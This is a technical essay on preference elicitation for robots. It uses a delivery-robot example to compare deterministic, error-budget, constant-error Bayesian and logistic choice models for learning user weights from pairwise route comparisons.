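For a single delivery, no series of answers can empty the feasible set. The favourite is the optimal route under the weights that produced it, so if the user keeps it, those weights satisfy the new inequality. If the user switches, the weights that produced the new route satisfy it, and they already fit the earlier answers because the learner took them from the feasible set. Either way, at least one set of weights remains feasible. Even if the user tossed a coin for every answer, the answers would look perfectly consistent, and the algorithm would still stop and return a route.

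A contradiction can appear only if the learner makes a query whose answer its earlier inequalities already imply. For example, suppose the learner has wrongly concluded that *w* is at least 50. If it offered a 40-second detour, a user with a weight of 30 would let the robot cross, which requires *w* to be at most 40. No weight meets both conditions, so the answer would reveal the mistake. But a learner designed to make as few queries as possible has no reason to offer that detour, because the answer would add no information if *w* were at least 50.

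Combining several deliveries produces such queries by accident. Suppose the same user mistakenly lets the robot cross the zone instead of taking a 25-second detour, and the learner infers that *w* is at most 25. On a second delivery, the detour takes 28 seconds. The favourite for that delivery is still the detour, so the learner pairs it with the crossing. The user correctly keeps the detour, so *w* must also be at least 28, which leaves the feasible set empty.

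The opposite mistake would stay hidden in this example. Suppose the learner has wrongly concluded that *w* is at least 50, and a second delivery has a 40-second detour. Every feasible weight then favours the detour over the crossing, so the learner has no new route to show and does not ask. This is another reason to treat the four contradictory users in the factory study as a minimum.

### The argument from speed

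The case for the deterministic model is that it needs few queries and simple computation, while a probabilistic model would be more robust but slower. Wilde and Kulić, who designed the deterministic model, already acknowledged in 2018 that real users would at least occasionally contradict their own choices, and proposed a probabilistic model as future work.

In their simulations, which used 5, 10 or 20 rules and randomly drawn weights, the algorithm converged quickly, after 4 to 12 queries on average, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of rules. But the simulated users followed the deterministic model exactly, so they never made mistakes. If users answered correctly 90 per cent of the time, only 28 per cent of 12-query sessions would be free of errors. Some of the problems were also easy. The learned route was better than the rule-abiding one in 57 per cent of trials,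 and when users' weights were high, the rule-abiding route was often already the best available.

The user study is better evidence because its participants were real people who did not always fit the model, and their robots' routes still became faster on average. But people do not necessarily want faster routes, and the researchers had no access to the participants' hidden weights. Wilde and colleagues accept that the final rules may not match what users would consider optimal.

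Treating each answer as an exact constraint simplifies some of the computation, but it saves less than it might seem to. Each answer adds one inequality to a list, moving between neighbouring corners is a standard step in linear programming, and there is no error rate to estimate. Finding the next route to show was still slow in the 2018 simulations, averaging 23 to 54 seconds depending on the number of rules and the range of the weights. Most of the difficulty lies in finding weights that lead to a new route, which a probabilistic learner also has to do. The probabilistic learner that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2019 uses the same equivalence regions, and after each answer it only has to multiply each region's probability by a number and rescale.

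The claim that a probabilistic model would need more queries appears in the 2020 paper on the user study and again in Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020). The user study included only the deterministic learner, so it offers no direct comparison. The 2019 simulation results are compatible with the claim. The probabilistic learner converged within 30 queries in 70 per cent of trials when simulated users were right about 90 per cent of the time and erred mainly on close choices. When they were right 80 per cent of the time regardless of the choice, it converged in 42 per cent. But the difference in speed from the 2018 simulations could come from the users and the rules instead of the learner, since the 2019 users made errors and had 26 to 52 rules, while the 2018 users made no errors and had at most 20.

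A more basic reason to expect slower learning from unreliable answers is that they provide less information. A perfectly reliable answer can provide one bit, but an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time at most 0.28. Narrowing a range of 100 seconds to one second takes seven perfect answers, but about 13 at 90 per cent accuracy and 24 at 80 per cent, even with the best possible method. The user's errors make these extra answers necessary, so a deterministic learner needs them too. If it stops after seven answers from a user who is right 90 per cent of the time, it has a 52 per cent chance of having accepted at least one false constraint.

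Fast learning can still be useful when the result is wrong, provided that the result is better than what the robot would have done otherwise. A learner that settles on a weight of 50 when the true weight is 30 makes the right choice for every detour shorter than 30 seconds or longer than 50. For detours between 30 and 50 seconds, it sends the robot around when the user would rather let it cross, which leaves the user up to 20 seconds worse off per trip. Reading the map literally, with a weight of 100, leaves the user up to 70 seconds worse off. This user is therefore better off with the mistaken learner than with none, and Wilde and colleagues defend their system on similar grounds.

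The argument fails for a user with a weight of 80 who mistakenly lets the robot cross at the first query. The learner infers that *w* is at most 50, and later correct answers push its estimate up to that limit. The robot now drives through the zone whenever the detour takes between 50 and 80 seconds, a loss to the user equivalent to up to 30 seconds a trip. Under the literal reading, the loss would have been at most 20. Learning has made this user worse off by sending the robot through an area they wanted it to avoid.

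The value of a short session also depends on how often the robot will use the result. Losing 20 seconds on each of 100 trips adds up to more than half an hour, while an extra comparison takes the user a few seconds. Asking each of the seven queries three times and following the majority would reduce the risk of error. If answers are independent and 90 per cent accurate, each majority is right about 97 per cent of the time, and the chance that all seven are right rises from 48 to 82 per cent. This would take 21 answers, all about a single zone. The factory participants gave about as many, but their answers had to cover a median of 21 rules.

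## Exact constraints with an allowance for contradictory answers

A learner can keep a set of possible weights, as in the deterministic model, without letting a single answer permanently rule any of them out. It treats answers as constraints that the true weights may sometimes violate, and limits how often or by how much.

For answer *k*, let v_k(w) be the cost of the chosen option minus the cost of the rejected one, calculated with weights *w*. The deterministic model requires v_k(w) ≤ 0 for every answer. A positive value is how much worse the chosen option would be for the person if *w* were their true weights. When the delivery robot's user picks a 50-second detour, v_k(w) is 50 − w, so a weight of 30 breaks the constraint by 20 seconds.

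### Slack variables

A *slack variable*, ξ_k, measures how far the weights break the constraint from answer *k*. The learner chooses weights that keep the total slack small:

minimise ξ₁ + … + ξ_n + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

subject to v_k(w) ≤ ξ_k − 1 and ξ_k ≥ 0 for every answer *k*

This is the objective of a support vector machine, a standard method for classification. Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia applied it to product choices in 2005, as Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser describe in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*. The 1 in the constraint sets the scale of the weights when no scale is fixed in advance. The term with λ favours small weights, which makes the learner less likely to fit the errors in a short list of answers.

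The robot example already has a scale, so the learner can leave out the 1 and set λ to zero. In the earlier run with a mistake, the first four answers were a wrong detour at 50 seconds, then correct crossings at 75, 62.5 and 56.25. Every weight between 50 and 56.25 fits these answers with no slack, so the learner still picks one of them.

Slack starts to help when answers conflict. If the learner next offers a 40-second detour and the user lets the robot cross, no weight fits all the answers. Any weight between 40 and 50 gives the smallest possible total slack, 10 seconds. If the user also lets the robot cross rather than take a 35-second detour, the weights that minimize total slack are those between 35 and 40. The estimate can therefore recover, but only if the learner offers detours that it has no reason to offer under its current estimate.

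The 2004 method of Toubia, Simester and Hauser has the same limitation. It relaxes every constraint by one shared margin, v_k(w) ≤ δ, and uses the smallest δ that leaves some weights feasible. Its rule for choosing questions always splits the feasible set, so the set never becomes empty and δ stays at zero. The margin matters only when the questions come from another source, such as a fixed questionnaire.

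### A budget of wrong answers

The learner can instead limit the number of broken constraints. With a budget of *E* errors, a weight survives as long as

(number of answers *k* with v_k(w) > 0) ≤ E

Suppose the robot run allows one contradicted answer. After the same four answers, weights from 50 to 56.25 contradict none of them. Weights below 50 contradict only the first, and weights from 56.25 to 62.5 contradict only the fourth. Weights above 62.5 contradict at least two. Every weight from 0 to 62.5 therefore remains possible, including the true weight of 30.

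*Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) uses integer programming to allow a limited number of answers to be treated as wrong. Each answer has a yes-or-no variable that marks whether it is treated as wrong, and a constraint caps how many can be marked.

Allowing for contradictory answers can leave a set of weights that is not convex. If a user picks a 50-second detour but refuses a 40-second one, an allowance of one error leaves the weights from 0 to 40 and from 50 to 100, because those in between contradict both answers. The learner therefore cannot tell from the corners of the set which weights between them survive. With several weights, the learner has to consider a separate region for each combination of answers it might disregard. For 20 answers and up to two errors, there are 211 combinations.

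Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, avoid this geometry by drawing a large random sample of weight vectors and counting the answers each one contradicts. They keep every vector whose count is within *k* of the lowest, so the set is never empty. Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability ρ, and a false weight vector disagrees with the true one on *m* of the queries. The false vector then contradicts m(1 − 2ρ) more answers on average than the true one. For ρ = 0.1 and *m* = 10, the average difference is 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a small *k* will usually remove the false vector.

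### What the protection costs in queries

A learner with a budget of one can continue the robot run by offering the 50-second detour again. The user now lets the robot cross. Weights from 0 to 56.25 each contradict exactly one answer, which is the most the budget allows, and all higher weights contradict at least two. The learner can therefore rule out the higher weights and treat all further answers as exact. Six more queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to 0.9 seconds. The run takes 11 queries, compared with seven for the exact learner, but ends near 30 instead of 50.

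Mathematicians call this problem the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, who each posed a version of it. One player thinks of a number, and the other has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, some of whose answers may be false. Finding a number between one and a million takes 20 questions if all the answers are true, and 25 if one may be false.

Rivest, Meyer and colleagues (1980), in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, studied questions that compare an unknown number with a threshold, much as a detour of a given length does. Their strategy finds one of *n* values despite up to *E* false answers, using about log₂ n + E log₂ log₂ n questions plus a term that depends only on *E*. They proved that other kinds of yes-or-no question cannot improve on this rate.

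For the robot, the best strategy with *q* queries reduces the 100-second range to a total length of

100 × (1 + q + q(q − 1)/2 + … + C(q, E)) / 2^q

where C(q, E) is the number of ways to choose which *E* of the *q* answers are wrong. The sum appears because each weight is compatible with one error-free series of answers, *q* series with a single error, and so on. The table gives the smallest number of queries that brings the total length below one second, and the chance that a user who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time stays within the budget.

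| Error budget | Queries needed | Chance of staying within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 48% |
| 1 | 11 | 70% |
| 2 | 14 | 84% |
| 3 | 17 | 92% |

A budget of two with 14 queries is slightly safer than asking each of the seven original queries three times, which takes 21 answers and works 82 per cent of the time. But even a user who makes no mistakes has to answer the extra queries. After seven queries, the exact learner has narrowed the range to 0.8 seconds, while a learner with a budget of one has narrowed it only to 6.25 seconds.

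### An error margin on each constraint

A budget of wrong answers treats a slip between two nearly equal routes and a gross mistake alike. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the size of the errors instead. They give each constraint its own margin, ε_k, and cap the total at Γ. Weights survive if there are margins that satisfy

v_k(w) ≤ ε_k and ε_k ≥ 0 for every answer *k*, with ε₁ + … + ε_n ≤ Γ

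In the four-answer robot run, a total margin of 10 seconds leaves weights from 40 to 64.4, which excludes the true weight. A total margin of 20 seconds leaves weights from 30 to 69.4, which barely includes it. If the user had made the mistake on a 90-second detour, keeping the true weight would have required a margin of 60 seconds.

Vayanos and colleagues consider their model more realistic than a cap on the number of errors because it permits mistakes only between options the person values almost equally. The gamble and kidney experiments found that people reverse close choices more often. But a distracted user can make a large mistake, which a margin small enough to be useful may not cover.

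To set Γ, the researchers suggest assuming that the value a person attaches to each option varies randomly, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For *n* queries and a desired probability *p* of covering the errors, they propose

Γ = 2σ√n · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard way to calculate normal probabilities. With σ = 5 seconds, ten queries and *p* = 0.95, Γ is about 37 seconds. The probability is only approximate, because the calculation lets positive and negative errors cancel, while the margins can only add up.

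### Choosing an option while many weights survive

A learner that keeps more weights is more likely to stop before it knows which option is best. It then needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and *minimax regret* is a common one. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, define the maximum regret of an option as the most a person could lose by receiving it instead of their best option. In terms of cost,

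maximum regret of P = largest value of c(P) − c(Q), over all surviving weights and all available options Q

The learner recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. If that regret is zero, the surviving weights all lie in one equivalence region and the learner can stop.

Suppose weights from 0 to 62.5 remain possible, and the robot can either cross the zone or take a 40-second detour to make a delivery. If it crosses, the user loses at most 22.5 seconds, when *w* is 62.5, but if it takes the detour, the user could lose up to 40 seconds, when *w* is 0. The rule therefore selects the crossing, which a user with a weight of 30 would prefer.

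Another cautious rule selects the option with the lowest worst-case cost. It would select the detour, which always costs 40, because the crossing could cost 62.5. This rule does not account for how much better the user could have done, so it will select a long detour to avoid a harm that may be small.

Minimax regret does not itself protect against wrong answers, as Escamocher and colleagues point out. Its guarantee holds only if the true weights are still in the learner's set. In the same run, the exact learner has narrowed *w* to between 50 and 56.25. It calculates a maximum regret of zero for the 40-second detour, but the detour is actually 10 seconds worse for this user than the crossing.

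### Results with inconsistent answers

Market researchers found the same failure in surveys. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that choosing questions to split the feasible set gave more accurate estimates than older designs when people made few errors, but not when they made many. The researchers attribute the lost advantage to early mistakes.

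Their remedy keeps several feasible sets and gives each a probability. If people choose correctly between two options 90 per cent of the time, the learner puts a weight of about 0.8 on the set that fits the new answer and 0.2 on the previous set, which ignores it. Repeating this step produces up to 2^q sets after *q* answers, or about a million after 20. The researchers used one error rate for everyone, estimated from a pretest, and found that predictions changed little over a wide range of rates.

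In simulations, accounting for response errors and adding prior information about people's weights improved the method where it had been weak. Toubia and colleagues also ran a field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and described the results of the new question-selection methods as promising. Unlike a plain error budget, this method needs a simple probability model.

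Vayanos and colleagues compared several approaches on 50 simulated users, with and without inconsistent answers. Their system chooses each query to improve the recommendation it can guarantee even if the user gives the least helpful answer. They also tested a probabilistic method by Sauré and Vielma (2019), which represents the likely weights by an ellipsoid, and a learner that asked random questions. The table gives averages after ten queries. Guaranteed value is scaled so that 0 is what the system could guarantee before any queries and 1 is what it could guarantee if it knew the weights. The rank is the recommended item's position in the user's true order, so lower is better.

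| Method | Guaranteed value | True rank |
|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.94 | 4.32 |
| Sauré and Vielma | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Random questions | 0.70 | 7.05 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 0.66 | 5.73 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.59 | 7.82 |

The robust method has a large lead in guaranteed value partly because it alone selects questions to raise that value. On true rank, which is closer to what a user would notice, Sauré and Vielma's method did slightly better after ten queries, but the robust method was ahead after five, at 5.65 to 7.53. The robust method may therefore be most useful when users will answer only a few questions.

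The methods compared here differ in how they select questions as well as in how they treat errors, so the poor result for Bertsimas and O'Hair does not show that a cap on wrong answers works worse than a margin. An experiment that gave every learner the same questions and answers would be a better test.

### How large the allowance should be

If the allowance is too small, the original failure returns. Suppose the learner repeats the 50-second query and the robot's user, distracted again, picks the detour a second time. A weight of 30 now contradicts two answers, so a learner with an allowance of one discards it permanently. If the allowance is too large, the learner asks many more questions or makes a recommendation before it has narrowed down the possible weights much.

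The allowance also has to increase with the length of the session. A user who errs in 10 per cent of answers makes two errors in 20 queries on average, but ten in 100. If the average size of an error stays the same, the total size of the errors grows in proportion to the number of queries. Under the formula, Γ grows only with the square root of that number, so a formula that gives a suitable Γ for ten queries may give one that is too small for 100.

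Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia set λ by cross-validation. They left out one answer from each person, fitted the weights to the rest, and chose the λ that best predicted the missing answers. This works well for a survey with hundreds of respondents, but a robot with 20 answers from one user has much less data. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) handles inconsistent choices differently, using a weighting scheme to determine how relevant each past choice is.

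Setting a budget from a pretest or an assumed error rate brings back some of the probability modelling that the approach was meant to avoid, but it still requires weaker assumptions than a full noisy model. With a budget of two, no two errors can rule out the true weights, even if both occur in the first two answers because the user misunderstood the screen. A model that treats errors as independent would assign such a cluster a low probability.

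In return, the learner gives up information about which surviving weights are more plausible. After 20 answers with a budget of two, it treats a weight that contradicts none of them the same as one that contradicts two. If errors are rare, the weight with no contradictions is much more likely to be correct, but the learner needs an error probability to calculate how much more likely.

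## The constant-error model

The constant-error model supplies the probability that an error budget lacks. It assumes that a person picks the lower-cost option with a fixed probability *p*, somewhere between one half and one, whatever the two options are. If c(P) is less than c(Q), then

chance of picking P = p, and chance of picking Q = 1 − p

With *p* = 0.85, the delivery robot's user makes the wrong choice in 15 per cent of queries, and the model does not explain why. Decision researchers call nearly the same idea the "trembling hand". As *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* describes it, people follow a strategy but with a constant probability pick one of the options at random. A random pick between two options is right half the time, so picking at random in 30 per cent of choices gives *p* = 0.85.

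### The update after each answer

The learner starts with a belief, which gives a probability to every possible weight. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in every weight that agrees with the answer by *p* and its belief in every other weight by 1 − p, then rescales so that the total is one. After *n* answers,

belief in w ∝ initial belief in w × p^(n − m(w)) × (1 − p)^m(w)

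where m(w) is the number of answers that *w* contradicts and ∝ means "is proportional to". If all weights start out equally likely, only this count matters. Each contradiction makes a weight less likely by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is about 5.7 when *p* is 0.85. A weight that contradicts two answers is then about 32 times less likely than one that contradicts none.

If *p* is 1, a single answer that contradicts a weight multiplies the belief in that weight by zero. Only the weights that agree with every answer remain, and they form the feasible set of the deterministic model. If *p* is one half, both multipliers are the same, so the answers do not change the beliefs.

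In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) derive the same update for choices among any number of options. They assume that the weights affect an answer only by determining which option the person truly prefers, so the strength of that preference makes no difference.

In their 2019 paper, Wilde and colleagues apply the update to equivalence regions instead of single weights. Each query defines a boundary in the space of weights. The update multiplies a region that lies entirely on one side of the boundary by *p* or 1 − *p*, and a region that the boundary cuts through by one half.

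### The robot example with 15 per cent errors

Suppose again that the user's weight is 30, that the learner begins with every weight from 0 to 100 equally likely, and that the user mistakenly picks the 50-second detour. The belief that *w* is below 50 falls from 50 to 15 per cent. The learner then offers a 75-second detour, and the user correctly lets the robot cross. Before rescaling, the beliefs are

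- 0 to 50: 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.128
- 50 to 75: 0.425 × 0.85 = 0.361
- 75 to 100: 0.425 × 0.15 = 0.064

Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.23, 0.65 and 0.12. From here on, the learner offers a detour whose length is the median of its belief about *w*, so it considers *w* equally likely to be above or below that length.

| Query | Detour offered and choice | Belief that *w* is below 50 | Belief that *w* is from 25 to 35 |
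|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, detour (mistake) | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 75, cross | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 60.3, cross | 39% | 8% |
| 4 | 52.4, cross | 67% | 13% |
| 5 | 37.5, cross | 90% | 23% |
| 6 | 22.1, detour | 83% | 39% |
| 7 | 31.1, cross | 95% | 45% |
| 8 | 25.8, detour | 91% | 69% |
| 9 | 28.9, detour | 85% | 66% |
| 10 | 30.8, cross | 96% | 84% |

Three correct answers bring most of the belief back below 50, and after ten queries the median is 29.7. The belief sometimes drops after a correct answer because choosing a 22-second detour also fits every weight above 50.

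The recovery depends on the choice of queries as well as on the update. Suppose the learner had received the seven answers from the deterministic run with a mistake, where every detour was at least 50 seconds. The constant-error learner would put about 90 per cent of its belief below 50, because six crossings in a row suggest that the first answer was a mistake. But it would spread that belief evenly from 0 to 50, since none of the queries divides that range. To get closer to 30, it would have to offer shorter detours.

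*Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes the method of always asking at the median. If every answer is right with the same probability, independently of the others, the median approaches the true value at an exponential rate.

### Convergence with the wrong accuracy

A learner rarely knows how accurate its user is. Let *q* be the accuracy it assumes, and suppose that it has *n* answers to the same query, *k* of them correct. The correct answers and the errors together have probability q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) if the weights lie on the right side of the boundary, and q^(n−k) (1 − q)^k if they lie on the wrong side. If the learner began with an even belief in the two sides, then

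belief in the right side = 1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^(n−2k))

The exponent is the number of wrong answers minus the number of correct ones, so one correct answer cancels one wrong answer whatever the value of *q*. If eight of ten answers are correct, learners that assume different accuracies still favour the right side, but one that assumes 85 per cent accuracy gives it a probability of 99.997 per cent, and one that assumes 60 per cent gives it 92 per cent.

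If the user's true accuracy *p* is above one half, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by a growing margin as the query is repeated. The exponent then falls without limit and the belief in the right side approaches one. This holds for any *q* strictly between one half and one, even if *q* differs from *p*.

Wilde and colleagues extend this to many routes. They prove that as the number of answers separating the best route from every other route grows without limit, the probability that the learner's best estimate produces the best route converges to one. They also prove that their way of choosing queries meets this condition. The proof gives no guarantee about how many answers convergence takes.

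In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) studies the same kind of update and does bound the chance of a wrong result after a given number of queries. His guarantee has a stricter condition, that the learner must assume an error rate above the true one, because an overconfident learner gives early mistakes too much weight. Suppose the user is right 85 per cent of the time and the learner assumes 95. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds against the right side by 19 and each correct answer divides them by 19, so on average an answer multiplies them by about 2.9. Almost every run still converges eventually, but a few runs with several early mistakes reach enormous odds in favour of the wrong side. If the learner assumes 75 per cent instead, the average factor is 0.73.

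A designer who is unsure of the user's accuracy should therefore guess low. In Nowak's formula, the guaranteed rate for a user who errs 15 per cent of the time is best when the learner assumes about 30 per cent errors. Because this rate is a worst-case bound, the same assumption may not be best for a typical session.

### What the proof depends on

The model's most demanding assumption is that errors are independent. Nowak's noise model treats each repetition of a query as a fresh draw. But a user who thinks a 50-second detour takes only 20 seconds will give the same wrong answer every time. Three identical wrong answers lower the belief in the correct side from 50 to 0.5 per cent, and further repetition lowers it more. Errors that come in bursts, for instance while the user is tired, are less harmful. The learner can still converge if correct answers outnumber errors in the long run, though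 it will be too confident in the meantime.

The user must also be right more than half the time on each pair. If they are usually wrong about a pair, the learner converges on the wrong option. If they answer at random, neither option gains a lasting advantage, but the learner can still strongly favour one. After 100 random answers, a lead of about ten for one option is normal, and a learner that assumes 85 per cent accuracy would then assign almost all its probability to whichever option was ahead.

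Repetition helps only if the queries are informative. When a query's boundary cuts through the correct equivalence region, the learner multiplies its belief in that region by one half whatever the user answers. Its belief in a wrong region on the side of the correct answer is usually multiplied by 0.85. Belief in the correct region can therefore fall relative to the wrong one even when the user answers correctly. Queries that include the best route avoid this, because that route has a lower cost than its rival for all the weights in its region. Wilde and colleagues report that learning makes little progress when most boundaries intersect the correct region. They add that after a wrong answer about the best route, the learner may take several queries to offer it again.

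Finally, the true weights must be among those the learner considers. If the cost function lacks a feature, there may be no correct region to find. Nowak offers a safeguard for when no hypothesis fits. The learner uses a third of its queries for the active method and a third for random queries, and derives an estimate from each. It uses the last third for queries where the two estimates disagree, then keeps the estimate that makes fewer mistakes on them. On average, the error rate of this estimate exceeds that of the better method by at most √(3/n), where *n* is the total number of queries. With 20 queries, the bound is 39 percentage points, which is of little use to someone setting up a robot.

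### An experiment with wrongly assumed accuracy

Wilde and colleagues tested how much a wrong value of *q* matters. They simulated users who answered correctly with a constant probability of either 0.7 or 0.85. The learner assumed the true value, or a value 0.1 too high or too low. They used two of their factory specifications, one with 26 constraints and one with 52. For each combination, they averaged 20 trials over 20 queries.

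Assuming too high or too low an accuracy had very little influence on the results, even though the assumed value changes how much each answer counts. For a user with an accuracy of 0.85, one contradiction makes a weight 3 times less likely if the learner assumes 0.75 and 19 times less likely if it assumes 0.95. But if all weights start out equally likely, those that contradict the fewest answers are the most likely under any *q* above one half, which probably explains much of the result.

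True accuracy mattered far more. At 0.85, the learner did about as well by the end with 52 constraints as with 26. At 0.7, it did worse with both, and with 52 it made only a little progress. The bound that Pallone and colleagues prove on the information in each answer helps explain the difference. An answer provides at most 0.39 bits at an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.12 bits at 0.7. Twenty answers can therefore single out one route from at most about 220 equally likely routes at 0.85, but from only about five at 0.7. No method of choosing queries can avoid this limit if the errors are constant and independent.

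The experiment is a mild test of robustness because the simulated users followed the constant-error model exactly. The learner assumed the correct form of errors and had only the error rate wrong. With 20 trials per setting, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

Every session also had a fixed length. The assumed accuracy affects the result more directly when the learner decides when to stop. Suppose the learner has to choose between two routes and stops once it is 95 per cent sure, and the user's true accuracy is 0.85. If it assumes an accuracy of 0.95, it stops after one answer and is wrong 15 per cent of the time. If it assumes 0.85, it stops once one route is two answers ahead, which takes 2.7 answers on average, and is wrong 3 per cent of the time.

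### Easy choices and near ties

The model's main weakness is that it treats all choices as equally reliable. A user with a weight of 30 has an easy choice when the detour takes 90 seconds and a hard one when it takes 31, but the constant-error learner uses an error rate of 15 per cent for both. If the user is right 99 per cent of the time on the easy choice, the answer should make the weights it contradicts 99 times less likely relative to the rest. The learner applies a factor of only 5.7, so it underuses the evidence. If the user is right 55 per cent of the time on the hard choice, the factor should be only 1.2, and using 5.7 gives the answer too much weight.

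People's choices do show this pattern. In the kidney experiments, participants were far more consistent on the obvious pairs than on the divisive ones, so no single accuracy fits both. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* (Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, 2024) reviews evidence that choices become more consistent as one option becomes more clearly preferable, and that people take longer over close choices. It also cites three comparisons in which models whose error rate depends on the strength of preference did better than models with a fixed error rate.

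Spiliopoulos and Hertwig still see uses for fixed errors because the method is simple, can account for mistakes from several stages of a decision that would be hard to estimate separately, and works even for decision rules that don't give each option an overall score. A designer can also set different error rates for different kinds of task. The general model in Wilde and colleagues' 2019 paper allows a separate accuracy for every pair of routes, and the convergence proof holds as long as each accuracy is above one half.

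Wilde and colleagues also see an advantage in ignoring the size of the cost difference, because a constant accuracy doesn't require a choice of scale. If accuracy depends on that difference, it also depends on the units in which the learner measures cost, so someone has to choose a suitable scale. When the researchers simulated such users, they had to set the scale by hand for each scenario.

Near ties are a particular problem for a learner that asks at the median, because its queries get closer to the user's true weight as it learns. In the robot example, the tenth query offers a detour less than one second from the point of indifference, yet the learner treats the answer as 85 per cent reliable. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) cites separate convergence rates for searches with a constant error rate and for searches in which the error rate approaches one half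 near the target.

Frazier and colleagues adapt the method to the second kind of search. Their algorithm repeats each query until one answer is far enough ahead to reach a chosen level of reliability before updating its belief. The number of repetitions needed grows without limit as the query approaches the target. The researchers prove that after *T* queries in total, the error is at most of order T^(−1/2 + ε) for any positive ε. At a rate close to 1/√T, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. For 85 per cent reliability, their simple stopping rule requires at least seven answers to each query, even from a user who never errs. That may be acceptable for a computer simulation, but few people would answer the same question seven times.

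The constant-error assumption does more harm when the learner offers more near ties. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues tested a learner that assumed a constant accuracy of 0.85 on simulated users who made more errors when the options were close. The learner performed well: in the harder of two driving tasks, three quarters of the trials were very close to the best behaviour after eight queries. But it chose pairs of routes that differed greatly in cost, and the users were right 94 to 99 per cent of the time on average, depending on the task. The learner had therefore assumed too much noise, which is safer than assuming too little, and had offered few of the close choices for which a constant error rate is most misleading.

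## Models in which close choices are noisier

A learner can treat near ties as noisier than easy choices by assuming that the chance of an error falls as the cost difference grows. The logistic model, the standard choice rule in current systems, has this property.

### Noise in the value of each option

Let the value of an option be its cost with the sign reversed. Suppose that each time a person considers an option, a random error is added to its value, and the person picks the option with the larger total. Economists call this a *random utility model*. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, trace it to Thurstone's work of 1927. If the errors are e_P and e_Q, the person picks P when

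e_Q − e_P < c(Q) − c(P)

The further apart the costs are, the larger the error needed to reverse the choice. The exact probabilities depend on how the errors are distributed.

Thurstone's model uses normally distributed errors. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation σ√2, so

chance of picking P = Φ((c(Q) − c(P)) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

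The logistic model follows if the errors have a *Gumbel distribution*, a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. Each error is then below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). Write a for exp(−βc(P)) and b for exp(−βc(Q)). The total for P is below t with probability exp(−a·exp(−βt)), and the same holds for Q with b in place of a. Replacing each total t by exp(−βt) turns the comparison into a race between two random waiting times with rates a and b, in which the larger total has the shorter wait. P wins this race with probability a/(a + b), which is the same as

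chance of picking P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c(Q) − c(P))))

In 1952, Bradley and Terry gave each option a positive strength. When options with strengths a and b are compared, the first wins with probability a/(a + b), its share of the total. Luce derived the same ratio in 1959 by assuming that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available.

The two formulas give similar probabilities except on easy choices. With σ = 12 seconds and β = 0.1 per second, both give an 88 per cent chance that a user with a weight of 30 will refuse a 50-second detour. For a 90-second detour, the chance of a mistake is 0.25 per cent in the logistic model and 0.02 per cent in Thurstone's. A learner that uses Thurstone's model will therefore revise its beliefs more sharply after a mistake on an easy choice. Simpson and Gurevych choose Thurstone's model for convenience, because it gives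 an exact probability for each answer when the learner's beliefs about the values are normally distributed.

### The rationality parameter

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow cost differences. The table gives the chance that a user with a weight of 30 lets the robot cross, which is the lower-cost option for all three detours.

| Detour offered | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
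| 31 seconds | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| 50 seconds | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 90 seconds | 77% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0, the person picks either option with equal probability. As β approaches infinity, the probability that they pick the lower-cost option approaches 1, and the model becomes deterministic.

The constant-error learner infers too much from near ties, and the logistic model corrects this. The tenth answer in the earlier run was to cross rather than take a 30.8-second detour. With an assumed accuracy of 85 per cent, this answer reduced the odds of a weight of 32 against a weight of 30 by a factor of 5.7. In the logistic model with β = 0.1, the factor is 1.1. The answer still separates weights that are far apart, reducing the odds of 50 against 10 by a factor of about seven.

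### Why the units matter

Wilde and colleagues' objection about units applies to β. With β = 1 and costs in seconds, a 20-second difference makes the user almost certain to choose the better option. With costs in minutes, the same difference gives that option only a 58 per cent chance.

With β = 1, the unit of time greatly affects what a learner infers. Suppose the user mistakenly picks the 50-second detour. A learner that measures in seconds concludes that the true weight of 30 is about 485 million times less likely than a weight of 70, which almost rules it out. A learner that measures in minutes concludes that it is only 1.4 times less likely.

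Converting β along with the costs removes this discrepancy, since 1 per second is 60 per minute. But even in fixed units, the same β produces different accuracy in different scenarios, which is why Wilde and colleagues had to set it by hand for each scenario. With β = 0.1 per second, a user is right 62 per cent of the time when routes differ by 5 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the time when they differ by a minute.

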